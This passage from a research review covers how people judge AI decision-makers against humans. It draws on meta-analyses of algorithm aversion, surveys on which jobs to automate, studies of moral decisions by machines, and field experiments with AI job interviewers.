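| Human alternative | Usually the participant | Usually other participants |
| Knowledge of past accuracy | 10 or 15 practice forecasts with results | None |
| Main measure | An all-or-nothing bet | Weight of advice |
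| Result | Seeing the model err reduced bets on it | The algorithm's advice counted for more |

### Why the task matters

These experiments used forecasts and estimates with a correct answer, and people may react differently to decisions that lack one. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online experiments with over 1,400 participants and two online field studies with over 56,000. People's view of a task could also change. According to Boston University's summary of the paper, people were more likely to click on an advertisement for dating advice from an algorithm when the text presented dating as something that benefits from a quantitative approach.

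In medicine, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed a different reason in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Patients resist AI, they argued, because they believe a machine misses what is particular to them, a concern the researchers called uniqueness neglect. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised, when somebody else was the patient, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

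The 2015 data already included suggestive evidence of this. Participants rated human forecasters as better than the model at treating each student individually, but not at treating each US state individually.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined the concerns about ability and individual treatment into one account. In their account, people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise they prefer a human. To test this, they pooled 163 studies with over 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 decision contexts. Coders rated how capable AI seems in each context and how much the context calls for personal treatment. One version of the analysis split the contexts at the middle rating on both scales. The table gives the average *d* in each group, where a positive number means that people preferred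 AI.

| | Little need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, a task they think AI does well and that needs little personal treatment. They are reluctant to use it for recommending films or diagnosing skin cancer because they consider those tasks personal, even though AI can match or beat humans at them. Running an experiment with human participants may need little personal treatment, but people doubt that AI can do it well.

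The positive result held when the team removed eight outliers (+0.27) and when they dropped the lower-quality studies (+0.23). They also replaced one or both ratings with ratings of how analytical or emotional each context is, but none of these combinations reliably identified a group in which people preferred AI. That is mild evidence against relying on the distinction between analytical and emotional tasks, which resembles the one Castelo and colleagues draw.

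The account explains averages better than particular decisions. Results within the favourable group had a standard deviation of 0.35, so if they follow a bell curve, more than a quarter would show a preference for humans. Coders also gave each context one rating, although people in different positions may see it differently. In MIT Sloan's own example, a recruiter considers the ranking of CVs impersonal, while the applicants consider it very personal. The newest articles in the pool date from 2022, so the pool offers little evidence about people who use chatbots every day.

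### How the study design changes the answer

The other large synthesis of 2025, on consumers, is *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025). It pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average *d* of −0.21, which means a random person judging the human option gives a higher rating than a random person judging the AI about 56% of the time. Li and colleagues found a similar average, −0.15, across 287 effect sizes from 119,358 people.

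Neither average is a good guide to a particular decision. In the consumer studies, 95% of true effects should fall between −1.20 and +0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve, people would prefer AI in about a third of settings. Some of this variation comes from how researchers set up their studies, as the next table shows. The consumer figures are averages for each type of study, taken from the analysis output that Zehnle and colleagues published. The figures from Li and colleagues are changes in *d* when the other features stay the same.

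| Feature | Consumer studies: average *d* | Li and colleagues: change in *d* |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability | Worse than the human −0.53, equal −0.23, better −0.11 | +0.48 if the AI is more capable |
| AI's role | Limited autonomy −0.05, extensive −0.28 | −0.34 if the AI acts instead of advising |
| Human alternative | Non-expert +0.01, expert −0.27 | Not tested |
| Name or form of the AI | "System" −0.17, "assistant" −0.22, "algorithm" −0.24, robot −0.83 | −0.38 if the AI seems human-like |
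| Response measured | Beliefs −0.11, behaviour −0.22, feelings −0.31 | −0.27 for behaviour compared with attitudes |
| Comparison | Different people judge AI and human −0.19, same people judge both −0.38 | No reliable difference |
| Reward for doing well | None −0.22, some −0.16 (no reliable difference) | +0.36 with a reward |

The two teams agree that people resist AI less when it does the job better than a human, and less when it advises than when it acts. Likewise, in the polls, many people accepted AI as an assistant but few accepted it as the sole decision-maker. The choice of human comparison helps to explain the disagreement that began with the two original papers. Logg and colleagues mostly compared the algorithm with ordinary participants, and consumer studies that use a non-expert comparison find no aversion on average. Patients and defendants, however, usually compare AI with a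 doctor or a judge.

The effect of what researchers call the AI is less clear. Robots provoked by far the strongest aversion in the consumer studies, but only 13 of the 440 effect sizes were for robots. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that Qin and colleagues instead found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms with no physical form. The result may depend on which robots and jobs a review includes.

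Estimates of aversion depend on what is measured, because people can think well of an AI and still dislike using it. Judgments of competence showed only about a third as much aversion as feelings did. It is less clear whether measuring behaviour changes the estimate. Li and colleagues found nearly the same raw averages for behaviour (−0.17) and attitudes (−0.12), and a clear difference only after adjusting for other features of the studies. In the consumer data, studies that recorded actual behaviour found slightly less aversion than the rest, but the difference could be due to chance.

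Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but their separate comparisons only weakly support this. Studies that used rewards or measured real behaviour found less aversion, though the differences were not reliable, and the few field studies found slightly more aversion (−0.25) than the others (−0.21). Their finding that aversion has declined over the years has stronger statistical support.

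The consumer data can also be used to test the two explanations from 2019 directly. Aversion was a little stronger for subjective tasks (−0.26) than for objective ones (−0.19), and a little weaker when the AI took account of a person's uniqueness (−0.13) than when it did not (−0.24). Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically reliable. The studies varied in so many other ways that real effects could be hard to detect, but the evidence is too weak to rely heavily on either explanation alone.

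### Cancer screening and custody

Qin and colleagues' account makes opposite predictions about cancer screening depending on whether patients consider the reading of a scan personal, and it has no rule for deciding that in advance. MIT Sloan treats skin cancer diagnosis as a personal task, which implies that people will resist AI even if it is more accurate. But screening is narrower than diagnosis. A program that checks thousands of images for the same warning signs has something in common with one that checks payments for fraud, a task for which MIT Sloan says people tend to favour AI.

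The Quinnipiac poll's question about medical scans assumed that AI was more accurate. Even so, among respondents who chose only a human or only AI, far more chose the human. That fits the account if people see scans as personal, but they may simply want someone to catch the machine's errors, whether or not they feel unique. The large majority who wanted both are harder to explain this way. Most of the research behind the account compares AI with a human, so it can explain why patients would refuse an AI-only screening programme but not which combination they would accept. Longoni and colleagues' finding that resistance disappeared when AI supported a doctor is more useful for that second question.

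A custody dispute seems easier for the account to predict. Few people think AI would judge one better than a professional, and hardly any decision depends more on the details of one family. Neither condition is met, so the account predicts aversion, which is consistent with the average for legal and public safety uses in the consumer studies (−0.45).

Qin and colleagues' rule may not give the right reason for parents' aversion to AI in custody cases. Suppose an AI spends days interviewing both parents and the child, and its decisions turn out better for children than those of judges who hear the case for an hour. It would be more capable than the judges and give the family more individual attention. If parents object to AI because it overlooks what is particular about them, many should accept this one, as Longoni and colleagues' patients did when the care was personalised. Qin and colleagues'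 rule still predicts aversion, because the task calls for personal treatment no matter who provides it. A parent who expects the judge to be biased against them might also prefer the AI, while the other parent prefers the judge because they expect to benefit from that bias.

Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI was 0.20 lower for morally relevant tasks, even with the AI's capability and the sensitivity of the data held constant, which suggests that something else is involved. Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, told MIT that the team does not claim its two dimensions are the only ones that matter. A parent could believe that an AI is competent and attentive and still insist that only a person who is accountable for the decision may take a child away.

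## Doubts about performance and objections of principle

A parent who believes an AI is competent but still demands an accountable human has an objection of principle, which remains however well the AI performs. Another parent may oppose the same AI because they expect it to miss signs of abuse. This is a performance doubt, and it would disappear if the AI did the task well enough. Both parents would tick "unacceptable" in a survey. To tell them apart, a researcher can ask them to assume that the AI does better than a human, then ask again whether it is acceptable. A parent who now accepts the AI had a performance doubt, while one who takes the assumption seriously and still refuses has an objection of principle.

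Forecasts of acceptance depend on whether doubts about performance or objections of principle are more common. Doubts about performance should fade as AI improves and people notice. People who object on principle have no reason to change their minds when AI improves, though they might do so as they get used to it or their values change.

### Which jobs Americans would give to AI

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School applied this test to paid work in *Performance or Principle* (2025). According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 US adults each rated ten occupations from a list of 940. They rated each one twice, first considering AI as it is now and then imagining an AI that outperforms people at a lower cost. About 25 people rated each occupation.

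Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with better, cheaper AI. Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, resistance comes from concerns about performance that fade as AI improves. Their figures support a weaker claim. Of the 70% of occupations that lacked support at first, two in five gained it with the better AI, which left 42% of all occupations without support.

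Friis and Riley class only 12% of occupations, about 113, as off limits because people find automating them morally repugnant. These include clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists. For about another 30%, people did not support even a better AI but did not find the idea repugnant enough to rule it out. Respondents did not support automating the work of nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians or bakers, for example. They may have doubted that AI could run a reactor more safely, and they may prefer human bakers.

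The repugnance scale runs from 1 to 7. Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists scores from both ends:

| More repugnant to automate | Score | Less repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
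| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

These are ratings of jobs, and a job combines many decisions with work that involves no decision about anyone. Of the ten occupations in the table, only the administrative law judge mainly decides other people's cases. Attitudes to a job can also differ from attitudes to a task within it. Friis and Riley list fraud examiners among the occupations where AI is capable but people resist it, yet detecting fraud was one of the most acceptable uses of AI in the study by Eriksson and colleagues. People may be glad for software to flag a payment and still want a person to question the customer. Replacing a worker also takes away someone's livelihood, so some answers may reflect sympathy for the worker.

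Support for AI as an aid was much higher. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article on the website of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, reports that 94% of respondents favoured using current AI to assist human workers, and nearly 96% favoured using more advanced AI. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* also gives these figures as shares of respondents. The 30% figure for automation is a share of occupations, so it is not directly comparable with the 94%.

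### Moral decisions by machines

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, studied single decisions, including parole. In most of their studies, online participants in the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine making a life-changing decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that decider to make it.

| Decision | Outcome described | Human | Machine |
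|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | None | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Missile strike on a suspected terrorist | Misses him and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | Child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery | Child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The parole gap is very large (*d* = 1.61). In the surgery studies, participants rated a machine that saved the child about the same as a doctor whose decision led to the child's death. In another version of the missile study, a successful strike raised the ratings of both the officer and the machine, but the gap between them did not reliably change.

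Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to the belief that machines lack a full mind. Participants in the parole study rated the machine lower than the human committee on its capacity to think and plan (2.73 against 3.88) and much lower on its capacity to feel (1.20 against 3.70). Together, these perceptions accounted statistically for about 60% of the gap in permissibility, mostly through thinking. In the missile study, feeling mattered more. Doubt that a machine can think through a parole case is a doubt about performance, which a more capable AI could remove. A demand that the decider be able to feel is harder to satisfy. But as with the five qualities that Eriksson and colleagues measured, perceptions of the machine's mind could have shaped judgments of permissibility, or the reverse.

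Good outcomes don't rule out doubts about performance either, since a participant may think one successful operation was lucky. Bigman and Gray tested these doubts more directly by giving participants success rates. When the doctor and the machine both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the machine. When the machine succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% chose the machine. At most 28% therefore had an absolute objection to the machine in this scenario, and some of those may have doubted the 95% figure.

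The result was different when people rated only one decider. Everyone read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Some then read about a doctor or a machine with that record, and others about one with a 95% record. The better record made no reliable difference, and the machine was still rated lower overall (2.49 against 2.94). Bigman and Gray infer that a machine's expertise reduces aversion only when a direct comparison makes it very obvious. But the better record didn't reliably help the doctor either. People may base their view of whether it is appropriate for someone to decide on that person's position, whatever their record, so the lack of a reliable difference is weak evidence that people object to machines on principle.

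As in the polls, an advisory role for the machine was popular. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose the doctor with the machine's advice, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the machine. Giving the machine an expressive voice and having it claim to have emotions did not reliably raise its rating. That test was weak, because participants still rated its capacity to feel at only 1.95 out of 5.

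More recently, *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) challenges the general view that people prefer humans for moral decisions, drawing on two experiments with 5,639 participants.

### How much better the AI would have to be

The switch from 7% to 72% suggests that many people would drop their objection if the AI brought a large enough benefit. Someone can want a human judge for reasons unrelated to accuracy and still accept an AI that would prevent enough wrongful convictions. A study that offers only one level of improvement would then class the same person as a principled objector or a performance doubter, depending on the size of that improvement.

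Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment to measure that price. They planned to assign about 1,500 US adults at random to one of four cases. Each case concerns either AI judges or autonomous weapons, and the AI either acts alone or has a human who authorises or can override each decision. The procedure has three main steps:

1. **Equal results.** Participants choose between the existing human system and the AI system when nothing suggests that either produces better results.
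2. **Growing advantages.** The researchers raise the AI's advantage in stages from 1% to 30%, and up to 100% for those who keep refusing. They do this separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. The level at which a person accepts is their switching point, and people who refuse at every level are "never-switchers".
3. **Trade-offs.** Participants say how much they would give up on one measure for a gain on another, such as less equal treatment in return for better performance.

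People who doubt an AI's performance should accept it once it has a clear advantage, while people with an absolute objection should never switch. Testing cost separately also matters, because someone who would accept an AI judge for fairer verdicts but never to save money is rejecting a reason for using AI, not AI judges as such. Friis and Riley asked about an AI that was both better and cheaper, so the responses can't show who objects only to using AI to save money.

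Participants can also change a $100 donation to a group campaigning against AI in that field. Anyone who does so gives up some or all of a small bonus, and one randomly chosen participant's decision takes effect. The experiment was registered to run from May 15 to May 29, 2026. The registry entry, last updated that month, lists the trial as "in development" and gives no results.

Research on autonomous weapons suggests that many objections depend on circumstances. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large American sample, tested concerns about accidents, responsibility and the indignity of automated killing. Attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people thought the weapons were compared with human-operated systems. But *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that such experiments have mostly surveyed Americans and often described terrorist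 targets, which may raise approval.

Opposition can also weaken for reasons unrelated to performance. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it. Opinions changed when respondents supposed that another country was developing them. People who would object to AI weapons even if they performed better may therefore still accept them if a rival is building them.

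Some people who oppose a use of AI say that good results would not change their minds. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, de Mello, Inzlicht and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright, and most of these opponents indicated that the consequences would not affect their view. An earlier version of the paper found this among opponents of legal AI, AI companions and AI-generated art.

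This is consistent with Friis and Riley's finding that support grows when AI is better, because de Mello and colleagues describe only the opponents. If 30% of people oppose AI in court and two-thirds of them would never change their minds, that is 20% of the public, and a majority could still come to support its use.

De Mello and colleagues also found that one general moral attitude to AI described people's answers best. This can be consistent with the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, in which acceptance differed greatly between uses and five perceived qualities predicted those differences well. A general attitude can make one person more accepting than another of every use, while both rank courts below office work. The moral attitude also predicted behaviour 75 and 573 days later. People one standard deviation higher on the moral scale used AI 42% less in a task, even when using it would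 have helped them.

### Four principles and a better judge

These studies measure how firmly people object, but not whether they have good reasons to. Suppose Louisiana replaced its parole board with an AI that makes fewer mistakes than any board, both in predicting who will reoffend and in applying the legal criteria. It treats similar prisoners alike, explains every decision in plain language and answers any question. Calvin Alexander could argue with it, which he couldn't do with a score. Anyone who still objects needs a reason other than accuracy or explanation. The strongest such reasons are accountability, judgment by an equal, mercy and the meaning of care.

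Accountability requires somebody to answer for a wrong decision, and an AI can explain a mistake but can't lose its job over one. An institution could have an official sign every decision without changing any, and sack the official if too many were wrong. This would satisfy some objectors, who only want someone to bear the consequences, without giving the decision back to a human. Others would call the official a scapegoat, punished for the AI's judgments. They want whoever decides to answer for the decision, which requires a human decider. Human boards often fail this standard too. A parole board that keeps a harmless man in prison rarely learns of its mistake, because he gets no chance to show that he would not have reoffended.

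A judge who is an equal lives under the same law as the prisoner and could one day be in the prisoner's position. The AI has never had reason to fear prison. But a human judge might have lifelong immunity from prosecution and, because of a brain injury, feel neither fear nor pity. If she is unacceptable too, being human is not enough, and the objection is about what a judge shares with the people she judges. Bigman and Gray found some evidence that people reason this way. In a further study, participants rated a human officer's decision to order a drone strike as less permissible when he was described as having little capacity to feel (2.76 against 3.24) or to think (2.71 against 3.27).

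A prisoner who expects a hostile board could also choose to give up the protection of being judged by an equal. If prisoners may waive that protection, it supports a right to ask for a human judge but not a ban on AI judges.

Mercy means treating someone more leniently than the rules require. A clerk applying the same cut-off from a printed table would have refused Alexander too, so the refusal doesn't show that machines lack mercy. The 2024 law removed the discretion to be merciful, and the imagined AI judge could be given that discretion. It might notice that a prisoner is old and nearly blind when a hurried board would not.

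If software that catches exceptions satisfies the objector, the objection was a doubt about performance. An objector who is still dissatisfied probably thinks that mercy is something one person gives another when they could justly refuse. On that view, an AI can reach the right result but can't be merciful. The view is coherent, but the prisoner is released either way and may not care about the difference. Discretion also carries a risk, because a board that is free to release one prisoner is also free to refuse another out of prejudice.

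Objections based on care are different, because it is unclear what "better" would mean. Suppose a dying patient exchanges messages with a chaplain every evening, finds them comforting, and then learns that the chaplain is an AI. If she is still comforted, the objection that AI can't comfort people was a doubt about performance. If the comfort disappears, part of what helped her was the belief that somebody had chosen to spend the evening with her, and better messages could not replace that. People probably reject machines as replacements for athletes for a similar reason, since a machine that runs faster than every human has not won the race. In such work, the human is part of what people value, so an AI that does the whole job better is close to a contradiction.

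Most decisions are not like this. Allocating the last intensive care bed doesn't involve keeping the patient company, so someone who insists on human nurses can consistently accept an AI that allocates beds. The meaning of care therefore explains Friis and Riley's list of jobs better than it explains objections to AI judges. Of the four principles, accountability gives the strongest reason to keep a human in charge of parole, but only in its stricter version, which requires the person who answers for the decision to have made it.

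### Whether people can imagine a better AI

All of these tests ask people to accept a premise they may not believe. A respondent who reads that an AI judge makes fewer mistakes may still picture a chatbot that gave them a wrong answer, and reject that instead. Researchers would then record a doubt about performance as an objection of principle. This could explain why AI in some occupations lacked support even when it was described as better. It is easier to believe that AI could outperform a file clerk than a reactor operator, whose mistakes could cause a meltdown.

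The word "better" may also not cover what a respondent cares about. Myers and Everett argue in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that a more intelligent AI is not necessarily a more moral one. Someone can accept that an AI judge knows the law better than any human and still doubt that it would be fair. This is a doubt about performance, but stipulating that the AI is better doesn't address it unless the researcher says what the AI is better at.

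But a failure to imagine a better AI can't explain every refusal. Respondents imagined one well enough to change their minds about more than a quarter of occupations. In Bigman and Gray's direct comparison, most people also acted on the stated success rates. And if any refusal could count as a failure to imagine, no answer could show an objection of principle. Researchers could check by asking participants afterwards how many mistakes they think the AI would make. Participants who repeat the stated figure and still refuse would give much stronger evidence of an objection of principle.

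An objection of principle can also be mistaken for a doubt about performance. De Mello and colleagues found that people with moral objections usually gave practical reasons for them. Someone who complains about errors may therefore still object however few errors the AI made. Inzlicht, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), takes a string of weak practical reasons as a sign of feeling, not thinking. But people can refuse to weigh consequences and still have thought about the question, as many opponents of torture would point out. People may also mention errors because they expect practical reasons to persuade others.

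People's acceptance of a hypothetical AI is no more reliable than their refusal. Riley warns that it is "easy for respondents to say all this hypothetically" and that they may be less comfortable once automation actually happens. Showing people real decisions avoids part of the problem. In August, Paoli (2026) registered an experiment, *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*, in which reviewers oversee how a human or an AI redistributes rewards among other people. The reviewers learn what caused the inequality, so they can judge by their own standards whether an allocation is fair. If they overrule the AI more often than the human when the allocations are equally fair, they can't be objecting to the result.

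## What people choose when the outcome affects them

People who reject an AI judge in a survey don't face the consequences of getting the human judge they asked for. When researchers give people real choices, those choices often differ from the preferences people state, even in something as minor as taking advice.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice …*, tested whether the kind of advice people prefer affects how much they use it. In two studies, participants forecast geopolitical events, saw advice from a human or an algorithmic source, and could then revise their forecasts. They also said whose advice they preferred. They preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in the second study they preferred a combination of both sources on either subject. These preferences did not affect how far the advice moved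 them. Their revisions depended on how far the advice was from their first forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them. For example, if someone who prefers human advice on politics gives a government a 30% chance of falling, the results suggest that a 60% forecast would move them about equally far whether it came from an algorithm or an equally confident human expert.

People's reluctance to revise their forecasts at all was a bigger obstacle to using the advice. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarises earlier studies in which people changed their forecasts only about half the time after receiving advice, whatever its source. The advice pooled many forecasters' judgments and would have improved accuracy on average.

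In those experiments, people received advice without asking for it, which may have weakened the role of preference. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost …* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants first had to choose an adviser. They tended to choose combined human–algorithm advice when it was available, but they revised their forecasts no differently for it, and having it available did not make them more accurate. When advice had a price, people asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy when they got it.

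So a poll about who should give advice measures which adviser people want to consult, which is a poor guide to how much they will rely on the advice. This applies to one of the most popular poll answers, that a human and an AI should both be involved. People may sincerely want the combination and still give its advice the same weight as any other. The source can matter, since Logg and colleagues found that people gave identical advice more weight when it was labeled "algorithm", but stated preferences did not predict when it would.

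### Job interviews with an AI

A forecast about a foreign government rarely changes the forecaster's life. A job interview can, and Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a field experiment on real ones. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 they randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications into three groups:

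- **AI interviewer** (40,103 applications). An AI voice agent interviewed the applicant by phone. It used the recruiters' interview guide and disclosed at the start that it was an AI.
- **Human interviewer** (13,557). A recruiter interviewed the applicant by phone, or in person if the applicant had come to a recruitment site.
- **Choice** (13,396). The applicant picked one or the other.

Applicants in all three groups knew that a human recruiter would review their interview and a standardised test, then decide whether to make an offer. The AI gathered information for that decision, a much smaller role than making hiring decisions without human review, which Americans rated so low in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues.

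Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% took the AI, including 82% of those who had applied online and 69% of those who had walked in. Convenience was probably part of the reason, because the AI was available at any hour, including right after the invitation, though this was less of an advantage for someone already at the recruitment site. The way applicants were asked may also have influenced the figures. At the sites, recruiters themselves asked applicants to choose, and it may be awkward to tell a recruiter that you would rather talk to a machine. Applicants who did not answer the invitation in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked whom they preferred.

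General attitudes to AI predicted the choice only weakly. Among applicants who expected AI to affect them positively at work, 77% chose the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected a negative effect. These figures come from a follow-up survey, and only 14% of the applicants it reached completed it. If the respondents are even roughly typical, most applicants who were pessimistic about AI still chose the AI interviewer.

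The AI's interviews also led to more hires:

| Share of all applicants who … | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| still worked there after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 100 more offers and 80 more people still in the job a month later. The additional hires do not seem weaker. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of those the AI interviewed were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of the others. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

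Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to the AI collecting more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. When the researchers asked recruiters to predict the results, only 15% expected AI interviews to lead to more offers, while 36% expected fewer. Most (61%) expected the AI interviews to be of lower quality.

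Applicants were about equally satisfied with AI and human interviewers. When asked whether they would recommend the firm to a friend, they gave it 8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one. They found the AI less natural to talk to, but only 3.3% of respondents felt it had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% for human recruiters.

The recruiters were more reserved, giving interview scores less weight when the AI had conducted the interview. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points when recruiters had conducted the interview themselves and by about 7 points when the AI had, after adjusting for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs. Recruiters also relied more on the language test after AI interviews. This need not be distrust of AI, since a recruiter who was on the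 call may remember things that a recording doesn't convey.

Professionals in other fields are also reluctant to rely on algorithms. Jabarian and Henkel cite research by Agarwal and colleagues in which people underused AI predictions in radiology and fact-checking. They also cite two studies, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang and by Stevenson and Doleac, in which judges frequently departed from algorithmic recommendations. These choices have serious consequences, but mostly for the patient or the defendant.

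The 78% comes from one firm and one type of job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, notes that this limits how far the results apply elsewhere. The applicants were also optimistic about AI. Among survey respondents, 47% expected it to affect them positively at work and 19% negatively, while American polls show far more worry.

### Applicants who drop out

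For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs in 2024 and received 3,296 applications from people in the United States. They then randomly varied the next step. Some applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and others were invited to a live video call with a human interviewer. Applicants in the largest group had to record answers to set questions and were told in advance whether an AI or the hiring team would evaluate the recording.

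Of those who only had to click, 85% continued, compared with 68% of those asked for a live interview (a group of only 94 people) and 40% of those asked for a recorded one. Telling people that AI rather than a human would judge them lowered completion by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A drop of six or seven points would also fit the data, but even that is small compared with the 45-point drop from asking for a recording.

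In YouGov's 2026 poll, 55% of Americans said they definitely would not let AI decide whether they get a job. If applicants acted on that view, a notice that AI would judge them should have driven away far more than one in thirty. The experiment did favour AI in two ways. The notice concerned the evaluation of an interview, not necessarily the final decision, and applicants who objected could not ask for a human instead. Even so, many people who say they would refuse an AI's judgment probably put up with it when a job is on offer.

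In a separate experiment with 606 people interested in such jobs, Avery and colleagues examined why recorded interviews deter applicants. Participants thought that employers invite more candidates to recorded interviews, which makes the odds seem worse, and they considered the process less fair, but neither complaint was about being judged by AI.

In *Better Together* (2025), an experiment with real vacancies, 4,323 applicants were invited to an AI-led interview and 1,108, about a quarter, completed it. It is unclear how many dropped out because the interviewer was an AI, since the interview took 30 to 40 minutes and nobody was invited to a comparable interview with a human. Avery and colleagues' results suggest that many would have dropped out of any long screening step.

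People sometimes respond less well to AI when money is involved. Jabarian and Henkel cite debt collection experiments by Choi and colleagues (2025) in which AI callers were less effective than human ones. Debtors may feel less obliged to keep a promise made to a machine, or the AI may have been less persuasive.

### Who should divide the money

Laboratory experiments have smaller stakes but can let AI make the decision. For *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) recruited 212 people, nearly all of them students, through a university laboratory in Hamburg. Most of them earned tokens in three ways: by a coin toss (luck), by counting zeros in a grid (effort) and by solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). The researchers then paired them, showed both members what each had earned, and asked whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. If the two disagreed,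 chance decided whose choice applied. Each participant did this six times with different partners, and one round determined their pay. The average payment for the session was €8.72.

The human was an uninvolved participant who received a fixed fee and was told to decide fairly. The algorithm drew on a survey in which 506 people had said how they would divide such earnings. If one person had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of those surveyed would have left the tokens alone and 22% would have split them, so the algorithm chose these options with probabilities of 76% and 22%.

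Participants chose the algorithm in 64% of cases. Chugunova and Luhan had expected most people to prefer a human unless the human might be biased. To test this, they told some pairs which of two paintings each partner and the human decider liked, because trivial differences like this are known to create favouritism. Participants chose the algorithm equally often whether the human might favour them, might favour their partner or had no information.

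That seems to contradict the hiring experiment by Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, where payments also depended on the choice but workers tended to prefer a human manager. One likely reason is that the two experiments involved different kinds of bias. Workers in the hiring experiment were more willing to pick an algorithm that ignored their gender, which people have experience of being judged on, while few people fear unfair treatment over a painting. The decisions also differed, since a hiring algorithm ranks people and Chugunova and Luhan's algorithm divided a sum of money.

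The description of the algorithm may also have encouraged participants to choose it. They read that it applied the judgments of several hundred people, so they could have been choosing a crowd over one stranger rather than a machine over a human. Chugunova and Luhan found no link between the choice and people's attitudes to risk, which counts against the idea that participants were avoiding an erratic individual but doesn't rule out a preference for a representative view of fairness. An experiment that offered a human panel as the alternative could settle the question.

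### Control or a better result

Handing over a decision usually means giving up some control in return for a better result. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested how people make that trade. Each participant compared a human expert with an algorithm. Either one could offer good or modest results, and could leave the final say to the participant or act without asking. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

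The researchers used three situations, with about 210 people in each. In the first, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, with an expected return of 3% or 21%. In the second, they received a real £1 to invest at the same expected returns. In the third, they imagined that a dating service would pick a match for them with 75% or 95% accuracy. The table shows how much of the variation in preferences each feature explained.

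| Situation | Algorithm's results | Expert's results | Control with the algorithm | Control with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 25.5% | 20.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Investing, real £1 | 24.8% | 21.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Dating, imagined | 10.1% | 7.5% | 14.8% | 13.3% |

In both investment experiments, people chose the higher return and otherwise had no reliable preference between the expert and the algorithm. With real money, control over the final decision had no detectable effect. In dating, control mattered more than accuracy. The average preference was 5.55, clearly favouring the algorithm, when only the algorithm left the final say to the participant, and 2.22, favouring the expert, when only the expert did. When both offered the same degree of control, people leaned slightly towards the expert, at about 3.1.

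Schaap and colleagues conclude from the second experiment that control is unimportant when real benefits are at stake, but the data don't justify so strong a claim. Control already had little effect on the imagined investment, so using real money changed the result only slightly. The two real returns also differed by only 18 pence, whereas the imagined investment was a tenth of someone's income, and people may care more about who controls a large sum. Finally, a return of 21% is seven times one of 3%, a gap that would outweigh most other considerations. The difference between investing and dating is much clearer than the difference between real and imagined money, but nobody in the dating experiment had to meet their match.

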